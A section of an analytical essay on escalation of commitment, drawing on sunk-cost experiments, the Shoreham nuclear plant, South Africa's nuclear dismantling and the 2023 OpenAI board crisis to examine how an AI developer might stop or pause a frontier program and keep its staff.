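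Other attempts have produced weaker evidence. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), 365 people invested more in whichever project looked more promising. Singer and Singer (1986) used only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, and found none. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior*, a 1996 experiment with 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but it also occurred without them. Responsibility probably makes people more attached to a program, but the evidence that failure strengthens the attachment is much weaker.

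### The wish not to waste money

People also continue a project because they have already spent money on it, even if somebody else made the original decision. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. In this group, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the remaining money to finish the plane. Another group read that an employee had suggested starting such a plane with the company's last $1 million of research funds, and 10 of 60 agreed.

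The gap between 85 and 17 percent exaggerates the effect of past spending itself, because $1 million would buy a much better plane in the first story than in the second. Arkes and Blumer ran the second story again with a budget of $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 agreed. But people in that version would have had to pay the full $10 million, while the first group could get a $10 million plane by paying another $1 million. This difference matters because, as the earlier cost-to-finish calculation showed, it can be right to complete a project that nobody should have started. Finishing still looks like a mistake in the first story, because the rival's plane was so much better.

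The experiment also suggests that most of the tendency to continue does not depend on personal responsibility. When the story was about "Acme Airlines" instead of the student's own company, so that participants had no decision of their own to justify, 37 of 58 (64 percent) still wanted to finish the plane.

In their best-known experiment, Arkes and Blumer arranged for the first 60 people buying season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to pay a randomly assigned price: the full $15, or $2 or $7 less. They excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples. Among the rest, those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets for the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly for the last five plays.

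The effect on behaviour over about six months is real but fragile. The groups were small, and the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. People with the $7 discount went about as often as people with the $2 discount, although they had paid $5 less. In a much larger field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues (2010) varied the price of a water purifier and found that people who paid more did not use it more.

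Arkes and Blumer think people dislike admitting that they have wasted money. In one of their questions, a person has bought two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 and one for $5, and can eat only one. The prices should make no difference, but 21 students chose the $5 dinner, 2 chose the $3 one, and 66 had no preference. The same feeling can prevent good investments. In another question, a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. Students were less willing to buy it if the company had just spent $200,000 on a new press of its own than if it had spent the money on trucks.

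Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three studies of waste that Arkes published in 1996. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, they report that two of the three replicated, and that participants in one of those two rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) is a meta-analysis that pools 98 measurements from many studies. It found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect, although the size depended on the decision. The paper distinguishes using something already paid for, like a theater ticket, from paying more to continue a project. The effect fades with time for purchases, but this does not establish that it fades for projects. The effect was stronger among students and young people, who are the usual participants in these experiments and seldom run large programs. Familiarity with economics did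 not reliably reduce it.

### Closeness to completion

Projects that have spent more are usually closer to completion, so experiments can easily confuse the effects of spending and progress. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*. They found that people were more willing to continue when a project was nearer completion, while the amount already spent had little effect.

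The preference for continuing nearly finished projects is partly sensible, because they usually cost less to finish. But people can also value completion for its own sake and lose sight of what the finished product will be worth. They may rely too much on the official completion figure, which can rise steadily even as the estimated cost of the remaining work rises. A board that asks only for the cost to finish and the expected value on completion has a better basis for its decision than one that is also told the project is 90 percent complete.

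The pull of completion appears to matter outside the laboratory as well. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed information systems auditors. Their answers implied that 30 to 40 percent of software projects escalate to some degree, and explanations based on the pull of completion best distinguished those projects from the rest. This is one of the few estimates of how common escalation is, but it depends on auditors' memories of projects they had reason to examine.

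### Reputation and political support

A manager who stops a program may also lose other people's trust. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, told 429 people about a chief executive whose nearly finished product had been overtaken by a competitor's. Participants rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence for finishing the product than for cutting the company's losses (d values of about 0.4), but saw little difference in ability.

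In a second experiment, each of 602 observers could send part of a small sum of money to a person who had made the same kind of decision about whether to continue a project. The experimenters would triple whatever the observer sent, and the recipient would choose how much to return. Observers sent 60 percent of their money to people who had continued and 47 percent to those who had stopped. This trust was partly justified, because in a third experiment people who chose to continue later returned 35 percent of what they received, compared with 31 percent for those who chose to stop.

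Participants were no more likely to continue when they knew others could see their decision. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have learned long ago how others judge quitting and apply that lesson even in private. If so, keeping a board's discussions confidential may not make stopping much easier. Umphres (2020) found that people who escalated seemed more competent if there had been an earlier investment, but less competent if there had not.

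People may place extra trust in someone who continues a program because continuing is consistent with what that person did before. A manager who announced at the start the conditions for ending a program could show the same consistency by ending it when they were met. These experiments did not test this, but the possibility gives a developer a reason to publish its conditions for stopping before it needs them.

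People who support a program for other reasons can also cite past spending to defend it in public. In 1981, Congress was reviewing the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, a canal that would give the Tennessee River a shorter route to the Gulf of Mexico. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Denton, who said that stopping after an investment of $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Denton represented Alabama, which the canal would cross. Arkes and Blumer concede that senators may have had other motives, but the senators evidently expected this argument to persuade people. Congress kept funding the canal, which opened in 1985.

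Supporters of a program can deliberately make it harder to abandon by building early. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said the trick was to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

In their meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) sorted the causes of escalation into project features, psychological causes, social causes and organizational structure. They concluded that researchers had concentrated on the first two and neglected the others. Individual bias may look like the main cause partly because it is the easiest to study in a laboratory.

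### When continuing is good judgment

Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) offered a rival explanation in *Information Systems Project Continuation in Escalation Situations*. They argued that a troubled project may contain valuable options that its formal budget leaves out. For example, a company might be able to build a later product on a disappointing database or use it for something else. In an experiment, managers from 123 firms were more willing to continue a project after bad news if it contained such options. They gave the most weight to growth options, which are rights to build further on the project.

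Suppose a project will cost another 30 to finish, the product will be worth 20, and the unfinished work has no resale value. Finishing loses 10. But if finishing also gives the company a one-in-four chance of a later product worth 60 after its own costs, that chance is worth 15 on average, and finishing gains 5. The company should stop if the chance of the later product is below one in six. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, so a manager who wants to continue can always claim it is high enough.

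Managers also seem to value growth options most and the option to abandon least, according to *Examining Real Options Exercise Decisions in Information Technology Investments* (Khan, Zhao and colleagues, 2017). Khan and colleagues suggest that managers see abandonment as a loss and therefore gamble on a recovery. Stopping can also damage a team's morale and credibility. In their own survey of 310 information technology professionals, Khan and colleagues found that people often used options at the wrong time. The managers in Tiwana and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been right that options have value but overestimated the ones that justified continuing.

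An experimenter can separate bias from judgment by offering an alternative that is better in every respect. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then let them swap it for one that was plainly better. Keeping the worse ticket preserved no future option that could justify the choice, but 23 percent kept it. About a third of the effect came from people's tendency to value what they already own. The experiment is better evidence of a real mistake than the radar-blank plane example, although most participants did not make the mistake.

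Real programs rarely offer such a clear choice, but later results can help show why companies continued. If one group of companies continues more often than another because it sees valuable options that the other misses, its extra projects should turn out reasonably well. If those projects usually fail at the next test, the companies probably continued for some other reason. Written records also help, because an option that managers described and valued before the bad news deserves more weight than one they identified only afterward.

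### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In most large programs, several of these causes operate at once. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied one example, the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the plant never entered commercial service.

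Ross and Staw used the Shoreham nuclear plant to examine a model in which the reasons for continuing a project change over time, and found that the case supported it. In the model, managers at first continue mainly because they expect a profit. When results disappoint, they continue because they need to justify themselves and look consistent to others. Later the project becomes so closely tied to the organization and its political allies that it can survive even if few people still believe it makes economic sense.

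The plant's early history fits the first stage. Demand for electricity was growing quickly and nuclear power looked cheap, so LILCO enlarged the design from 540 to 820 megawatts. Local opponents fought the plant at long licensing hearings, and LILCO did not receive a construction permit until 1973. For the rest of the decade, changing safety rules and poor productivity repeatedly raised the cost. Each new estimate gave LILCO a reason to reconsider, but by then the company had spent more and could tell itself that the plant was closer to completion. The psychological and social causes should have been strongest in this period.

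After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal regulators began requiring emergency plans for the area around each nuclear plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, where the Shoreham plant stood, concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The federal government and the nuclear industry wanted the plant to open, partly because a closure would encourage opponents of other plants.

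By then LILCO had a strong financial reason to continue. The plant was almost complete, so little of its total cost remained. Regulators normally let a utility recover a plant's cost from its customers once the plant was in use, but LILCO could not be sure of recovering it if the plant never opened. In 1984 the company nearly went bankrupt and stopped paying dividends on its ordinary shares. A new chief executive took over that year and kept trying to open the plant for another five years. This makes sense if closing the plant without compensation would have ruined the company, but is hard to explain as a wish to justify an old decision.

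The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) gave up its Shoreham nuclear plant when New York State offered the company a way to survive without it. Under an agreement announced in February 1989, LILCO would transfer Shoreham to a state authority for one dollar, and the state would support rate increases that let the company recover much of its loss. Customers paid most of the cost of abandoning the plant through their bills. Federal regulators granted Shoreham a full operating licence in April, but LILCO's shareholders still approved the agreement in June.

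The nuclear executive was therefore wrong that enough steel and concrete would make a plant impossible to stop, but right that it would make stopping expensive. Shoreham is a single case that attracted attention because it was so extreme, but it is still a reason for caution about remedies aimed at managers' psychology. Even an unbiased manager might have continued in the mid-1980s, and the better time to stop was probably ten years earlier.

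### Who stops well

Drug development offers a larger sample, with a test at each stage. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials compare it with existing treatment in many more patients. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared large, established companies with small ones that had not yet brought a drug to market and often had only one promising candidate.

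The small companies were more likely than established ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval, which suggests that they were not simply better at recognising promising drugs. The pattern was stronger among small companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, even when stopping would have been better for shareholders. Established companies could move money and staff to other projects.

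The two groups also differed in experience, and the small companies may have started with worse drugs. But inexperience does not easily explain why cash made the problem worse. A company short of money has to persuade new investors before each expensive trial, while one with large reserves can continue without doing so.

A company with one main product should expect its own managers to read ambiguous evidence in favour of continuing. This applies to an AI developer that earns nearly all its income from one family of general-purpose models. It may be able to drop a particular model quite easily, because it is usually already working on a successor, but ending the whole program would be more like a small company abandoning its only drug. A conglomerate such as Google's parent, Alphabet, at least has other businesses to run. Cash reserves can pay for an exit, but they can also pay for several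 more years of the program.

Guler (2007) found in *Throwing Good Money After Bad?* that venture capital firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though the expected gains from continuing were falling. Investing in rounds should make stopping easier, because firms can withdraw after each one, and so should holding many investments at once. Guler traced the pattern partly to politics within the firms and partly to their relations with other investors. A partner who gives up on a start-up has to explain the loss to colleagues and to the people whose money the firm manages.

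In *Pulling the Plug* (2018), Guler found that venture capital firms that were better at ending unsuccessful investments also performed better overall. This ability may explain only part of their success, since well-run firms may be good at many things. Holding many projects makes each one easier to give up, but someone still has to make an unpopular decision.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

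Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). Students who had made a failing business decision put less money into it afterwards if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change course if they missed it. Making failure less threatening to the decision-maker also helped, as did judging people on how carefully they decided instead of on the outcome. All three methods reduce the need to prove that the first decision was right.

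Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) reached a similar result with managers in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. In a simulated product launch, many managers stayed with a losing product. They were more willing to drop it if they had committed to a definite stopping rule before the launch. Giving people better information is a weaker remedy, since they can interpret it to suit the decision they prefer. Khan and colleagues found, however, that presenting the net effects of each choice more simply reduced mistakes, particularly when managers had many projects.

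In an experiment, the researcher sets the target and reports honestly whether the participant has met it, but in a company the people running the program often do both jobs themselves. They can lower the target, change how they measure it or postpone the test. The laboratory evidence is therefore stronger support for a stopping rule that someone outside the program can enforce than for one that its managers can rewrite.

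### A new decision maker

Boulding and colleagues also found that people were more willing to drop the product if they had not made the decision to launch it. Staw's original experiment and its replication had similar results. In the replication, people who had inherited a failing choice gave it $1.4 million less than people who had made the choice themselves.

*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks whose senior managers had left were more likely to recognise bad loans and write them off. An early write-off is honest, but it also lets a newcomer blame the loss on a predecessor, so some new managers may write off too much.

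The threat of being replaced can discourage people from reporting bad news. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a large bank that watched risky borrowers more closely or gave them to a different lending officer. They report that these measures reduced escalation when used, but that officers became reluctant to put borrowers in the risk category that triggered them. People who measure a program's safety have a similar reason to avoid reporting a bad result if they would automatically lose the program because of it. A developer can reduce this problem by having someone outside the program measure its safety.

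A new decision maker may also be less useful when the organization planned for an exit from the start. Boulding, Guha and Staelin raised this doubt in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (2016), which examined projects set up as real options. Newcomers also know less about the program and may abandon something valuable because they do not understand it. At Shoreham, a new chief executive was not enough, because the financial penalty for closing the plant stayed the same.

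### Funding in stages

Many companies divide development into stages and require approval before each one, a system known as stage gates. This creates regular opportunities to stop and limits spending between reviews, but it helps only if reviewers are prepared to refuse the next payment. The drug companies and venture capital firms already worked this way, and many still continued too long.

Reviewers can also stop too early. Long, Nasiry and Wu (2020), in *A Behavioral Study on Abandonment Decisions in Multi-Stage Projects*, gave participants repeated choices between continuing and abandoning a project. Participants often abandoned projects too late, but sometimes too soon. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in two experiments with innovation managers that an earlier mistake affects the next decision, and that wrongly cancelling a project has a different effect from wrongly continuing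 one. A company that counts only the failing projects it continued will therefore overlook those it wrongly cancelled.

Strict gates have a particular drawback for new technologies. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, found that rigid criteria made projects less flexible and prevented teams from learning as they went. This supports McGrath and colleagues' objection to fixing every condition at the start. A developer can address this objection by letting commercial goals change while keeping a few safety limits fixed.

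Most experiments on these remedies last less than an hour and involve imaginary money, so they can identify a tendency better than they can measure its size in a large company. They also leave out suppliers, politicians and colleagues, who might make stopping much harder. But a company has tools that a lone participant lacks, such as outside auditors and the power to withhold the next year's budget. The bank and venture capital studies are closer to a large technology program, but a typical decision in them concerned one loan or one start-up, and the organization could stop without closing itself down.

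## Staff whose work and identity depend on the program

A developer that ends its only program may have no other work for most of its staff, whereas a bank that writes off a loan can assign the loan officer to another borrower. Some of the developer's staff could also continue the program at another company.

Staff can make it harder to abandon a program. Their skills may have few other uses, their pay may depend on the program continuing, and their identity may come from the work. They can also leave for a rival, which weakens the developer and keeps the technology advancing. Money solves some of these problems much better than others.

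| Obstacle | What money can do | What it leaves unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialized skills | Replace lost income and pay for retraining | The next job may be less interesting or less senior |
| Shares and bonuses | Make up nearly all of the loss, if the developer has the cash | The two sides must agree on what the shares would have been worth |
| Professional identity | Very little | Staff need other work that they respect |
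| Freedom to join a rival | Pay people to stay, or to wait before moving | Rivals can bid more, and some people will move for the work itself |

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. By 1989 it had completed six devices and made the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. The devices used a simple design in which a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

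Estimates of how many people worked on South Africa's nuclear weapons program differ because they cover different groups. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) covers only the two units that worked on the explosives themselves, and gives about 230 employees at the end and about 400 over the program's life. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons, puts the final workforce at 300. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives 400 at the peak and about 1,000 overall, which presumably includes people who enriched the uranium.

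The need to keep staff busy may have prolonged South Africa's nuclear weapons program. In 1985 the government limited the arsenal to seven devices, so the weapons factory would soon run out of work. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that managers at Armscor, the state arms company that ran the factory, then promoted more advanced weapons for funding and prestige, with little sign that the armed forces wanted them. Armscor spent about $10 million on a new laboratory complex, called Advena, and on improving the old factory. An Armscor official gave the Institute for Science and International Security a milder explanation, that advanced research kept the scientists interested in their work on the simple devices.

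F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989, as the war in Angola was winding down, and saw the country's nuclear weapons as an obstacle to ending its isolation. He gave the written order to dismantle them on 26 February 1990. Barletta and Ellington report that he chose to take apart one complete device at a time, which kept some deterrent until the end. Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist who audited the process, thought this slower method would also help the team get used to the decision.

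The dismantling was as secret as the program had been. Staff moved the uranium to a research centre at night, and Armscor withdrew the soldiers guarding the road because they attracted attention. Workers removed walls and dug up the floor of the uranium workshop so that the government could plausibly deny that the program had existed. All the uranium was back in storage by September 1991. But SIPRI reports that, apart from the missing uranium, the weapons stayed intact until 1993 in case the government wanted to restart the program, so for about two years it was closer to being suspended than ended.

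Most of the staff first stayed on to take apart what they had built. Half of Advena's workforce lost their jobs in 1991, according to SIPRI. In 1992 the site passed to Denel, a new state company meant to support itself commercially, and staff tried to sell products such as explosive charges for mining. The Pretoria report says this looked promising at first but failed, and that the site closed in 1993. Denel transferred some of the remaining staff to other work and laid off the rest. Those laid off were looking for jobs at a bad time, because Armscor had begun cutting its much larger general workforce in 1989.

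The University of Pretoria surveyed former staff. Of those laid off, 71 percent were "very dissatisfied", compared with 8 percent of those transferred and 6 percent of those who had resigned. Income rose or stayed the same for 78 percent of the people who joined another firm, but fell for 84 percent of those who retired, became unemployed or started a business. People who resigned could wait for a good offer, so the transferred staff are a better comparison for those laid off. The transferred staff's answers suggest that people minded losing their jobs much more than the end of the program.

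In March 1994, 16 former staff threatened to reveal secrets "to the highest bidder" unless their severance terms improved. Armscor obtained a court order to silence them. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), a US military summary based partly on South African press reports, adds that they threatened to expose the program's foreign suppliers and offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries. Preventing the dispute would have been cheap, because several years' pay for 16 people would have been a modest part of the weapons program's annual running cost, which was about $6–7 million near the end.

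Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency first visited South Africa in November 1991, before the government admitted that it had had nuclear weapons. De Klerk disclosed the program in March 1993, and that July the inspectors watched Armscor fill the underground test shafts with concrete. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled all the devices. SIPRI describes another inspection of the sites in 2004 and a formal finding in 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

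Inspectors could check buildings and uranium, but they couldn't check what knowledge former staff kept. SIPRI suggests that, while underemployed South African engineers were looking for work, magnet-making at the former weapons factory may have benefited the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to other countries. The link is uncertain, but the possibility shows why a developer that stops for safety reasons has to care where its former staff go.

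### The end of American nuclear tests

The United States treated its weapons scientists much more generously when it stopped nuclear testing. Its last test of the Cold War era was in September 1992. In October, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that suspended tests for nine months, allowed a small number afterwards, and banned them from late 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the suspension in 1993 and never used the permitted tests.

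Congress then gave the weapons laboratories a new mission called stockpile stewardship. Scientists would keep the existing weapons reliable by examining ageing parts, simulating explosions on supercomputers, and running experiments that stopped short of a nuclear chain reaction. The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on this for ten years. The program also paid for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which gave physicists a reason to come there even if they had no interest in designing bombs.

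In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began fieldwork at Livermore in the 1980s, explains why its scientists depended on nuclear tests for more than their salaries. He describes the tests as something like initiation ceremonies. Newcomers earned respect by helping to prepare a device, often over years, and then waiting with their colleagues to see whether it worked. A successful test also reassured the scientists that they understood and controlled the weapons, which supported their belief that nuclear deterrence was safe. Many held liberal political views and thought of their work as preventing war.

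A halt to testing therefore removed the main way designers proved themselves, even though they kept their jobs. Stewardship gave them a substitute that fit their existing beliefs, because they could still see themselves as the people who made deterrence dependable. Gusterson's later work describes a generation of designers who had learned from simulations and old records, and whose older colleagues worried about their judgment. Higher pay would not have eased that worry, but a demanding new scientific problem might have.

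The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that weapons designers rely on judgment that nobody has fully written down and that people learn by working with experienced colleagues. If a country stopped designing and testing for long enough, it could lose some of this ability and have to reinvent it. Stewardship was partly an attempt to prevent that loss.

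The test halt therefore paused testing while the rest of the weapons program continued. Clinton supported a test-ban treaty on the official condition that the country stay ready to resume testing, and the laboratories' directors have to report every year on whether tests are needed. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests to begin again, but the energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. A debate about resuming tests was possible because the government had kept the test site, the laboratories and the staff.

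Stewardship made the halt easier for the laboratories to accept. This mattered because their directors could have done great damage by telling Congress that the weapons were unreliable. South Africa spent far less on its staff, although it gave up far more. A new mission close to the old one suits a pause because it keeps the team together, but for an exit the staff need equally absorbing work that does not keep the program ready to restart.

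### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

Unlike weapons scientists, AI researchers can easily take their program to a competitor. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group.

On 20 November 2023, OpenAI staff published a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Roughly 500 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed at first, and more than 700 eventually did, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who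 had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. News reports at the time suggested that the sale would collapse if Altman did not return. It went ahead after the board agreed to reinstate him.

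The revolt does not show how much the money mattered. Many employees were loyal to Altman, the board had barely explained its decision, and it was hard to refuse to sign when nearly every colleague had. The board also had not announced any stop to the program. Staff might react differently to a pause if their employer had explained the danger and planned for it.

The threat was powerful because the staff could have continued nearly the same work at Microsoft, which had computing power and a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology. The board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but using it might have left OpenAI with almost no staff while the program continued under another owner. The online essay *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests that a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can,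 could face a backlash of similar size if it paused overnight.

### What staff own now

Employees of the main AI developers now have much more to lose than they did in 2023. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so staff depend on the company to arrange or approve sales.

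Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Nearly all the money from the offering went to the company, so existing shareholders, including employees, sold very little. Employees will be able to sell more easily in future, but for now much of their wealth still depends on Anthropic's share price. Google and Meta also pay staff partly in shares, but those companies have large advertising businesses that would survive the end of an AI program.

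Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees who each own $3 million of its shares, and the shares would lose 80 percent of their value if the developer abandoned the program for good. The staff would lose $7.2 billion in total. A year's paid leave at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 billion and make up only about a fifth of that loss. If each employee had already sold half of their shares to outside investors, the staff's loss would fall to $3.6 billion.

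Regular share sales therefore make it easier for staff to accept abandoning the program. The sales shift part of the loss to outside investors without reducing the total, but those investors cannot walk out and rebuild the program at a rival. Sales also make it easier for employees to leave at any time, which a developer may dislike. Recent recruits may still have most of their shares, and a rival would find them easiest to tempt with a new grant. Even the full $7.2 billion is only about a tenth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers within a year.

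Shares can also affect what people are willing to say. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report, and he kept the shares. An employee with bad news about a model's safety may face a similar choice between speaking up and keeping their shares, before any formal decision to stop the program.

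### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support work with other countries on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

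The number of signatories grew quickly. akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 names. The statement's site showed 1,171 the next day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure that afternoon. Willison reported the highest exact count, 1,324, in early August.

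| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |
| Total | 1,134 |

Google is many times larger than Anthropic, so its 191 signatories are a tiny share of its staff. The list includes people with influence over their companies, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It also includes 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, who did not give their names publicly. Some may have feared consequences at work, and others may have wanted privacy.

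Most people gave up little by signing the open letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement that the world may at some point need to slow frontier development. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore publicly agreeing with their own bosses. The letter does not commit anyone to stopping work, accepting less pay or leaving a company that refuses to slow down.

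The signatories also asked for tools that would apply to the whole frontier, which would keep each company from falling behind the others. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the site that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signed statement is good evidence that many insiders think a coordinated slowdown might become necessary, but it is very little evidence of whether they would stay if their own employer stopped alone and their shares collapsed.

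The statement could still make a pause easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In 2023, OpenAI employees could see that almost all their colleagues wanted Altman back, which made it safer to join them. An employee who would accept a pause can now see that hundreds of colleagues at least take the idea seriously, and a manager who proposes one is less likely to seem eccentric.

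### Keeping staff during a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* offers the most direct list of remedies. A developer would warn staff when a pause became likely, perhaps using an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether it will happen. It would keep an up-to-date plan for moving people to other work and offer unhappy staff paid leave, for several years if necessary. It would also pay people mainly in money instead of shares. By its own account, the essay was written with almost no knowledge of how the companies are run internally, so these are ideas for a developer to test.

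Early notice of a pause lets staff plan and makes the pause less likely to look like a coup, but rivals also learn when to start recruiting. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing a general plan well in advance, so that staff already know what they would do and be paid, and by keeping the final warning short. The board could then also discuss a pause without having to work out terms for thousands of people in a few days.

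Other work is the best remedy for people who care more about the job than the money. One reader of the essay proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a project they would join if training stopped. Another pointed out that many people, such as those who keep servers running, could carry on much as before. Researchers who build more capable models would have to change the most. They could move to safety work, which would be easier if the company already had a large safety effort, though some safety research also makes models more capable. Like stockpile stewardship, safety work would keep the team ready to resume.

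Paid leave has a precedent. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using contracts that barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while it continued to pay them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements of this kind, so a developer there would have to persuade staff to stay, for example by paying a bonus in instalments to those who remained employees. Rivals have offered exceptional researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more, so this might keep most of the staff but not the few whom competitors want most.

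Paying in cash removes much of the financial reason to oppose a stop, but it uses up money that the developer would need for its other exit costs. Another of the essay's readers suggested buying back shares that employees already own. But a company that does this at a high price just before it announces a pause is paying its staff at the expense of its other shareholders, who could sue. A listed company would also have to consider insider trading rules. A regular program of share sales to outside investors, established long before anyone proposes a pause, avoids most of these problems.

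The readers also raised the more basic objection that paying a developer's best people to stay idle delays its rivals only until they have trained replacements. AI may shorten that delay. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a rival with similar models may need fewer experienced people than it once did. Keeping staff from moving is probably still worth the cost for a pause of a few months, but it is a weak way to hold back a technology for years.

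*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* starts from the opposite problem, in which staff want to slow down and their employers do not. It proposes that researchers pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if a minimum number of people at every leading developer do the same. They could take leave, refuse all work except safety work, or walk out. Until enough people had signed, a website would keep their names secret and publish each company's total without naming the company.

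The condition protects researchers from acting alone, which is the main weakness of resigning individually. It also gives every company's staff a veto. If the minimum were 100 people at each developer and one had only 80 willing to sign, the pledge would not take effect, even if thousands had signed elsewhere. Leaving that developer out would make the pledge easier to trigger but would let its program continue. One reader estimated that the less cautious developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage without them might achieve little.

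A pledge to stop work and lose several months' pay would show more commitment than a signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, but only if people believed the pledge's condition might be met. Otherwise, they would risk nothing by signing. The proposal lists several things that could deter people. They could lose their jobs, some could not afford months without income, and foreign researchers on common US work visas would have about 60 days to find another sponsor. Organizers would also have to confirm where people worked without alerting their employers, a problem the proposal does not solve. A developer that wanted its staff to be able to act on their concerns could remove several of these barriers by promising that nobody who joined such a stoppage would lose their job or visa sponsorship.

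## Rivals that continue when one developer stops

Even if a developer persuades its staff to accept a stop, it may achieve little because its rivals can continue. It would lose customers while other developers, possibly less careful ones, kept advancing the technology. Every developer can make this argument for continuing, so they may all continue even if each would prefer that they all stopped.

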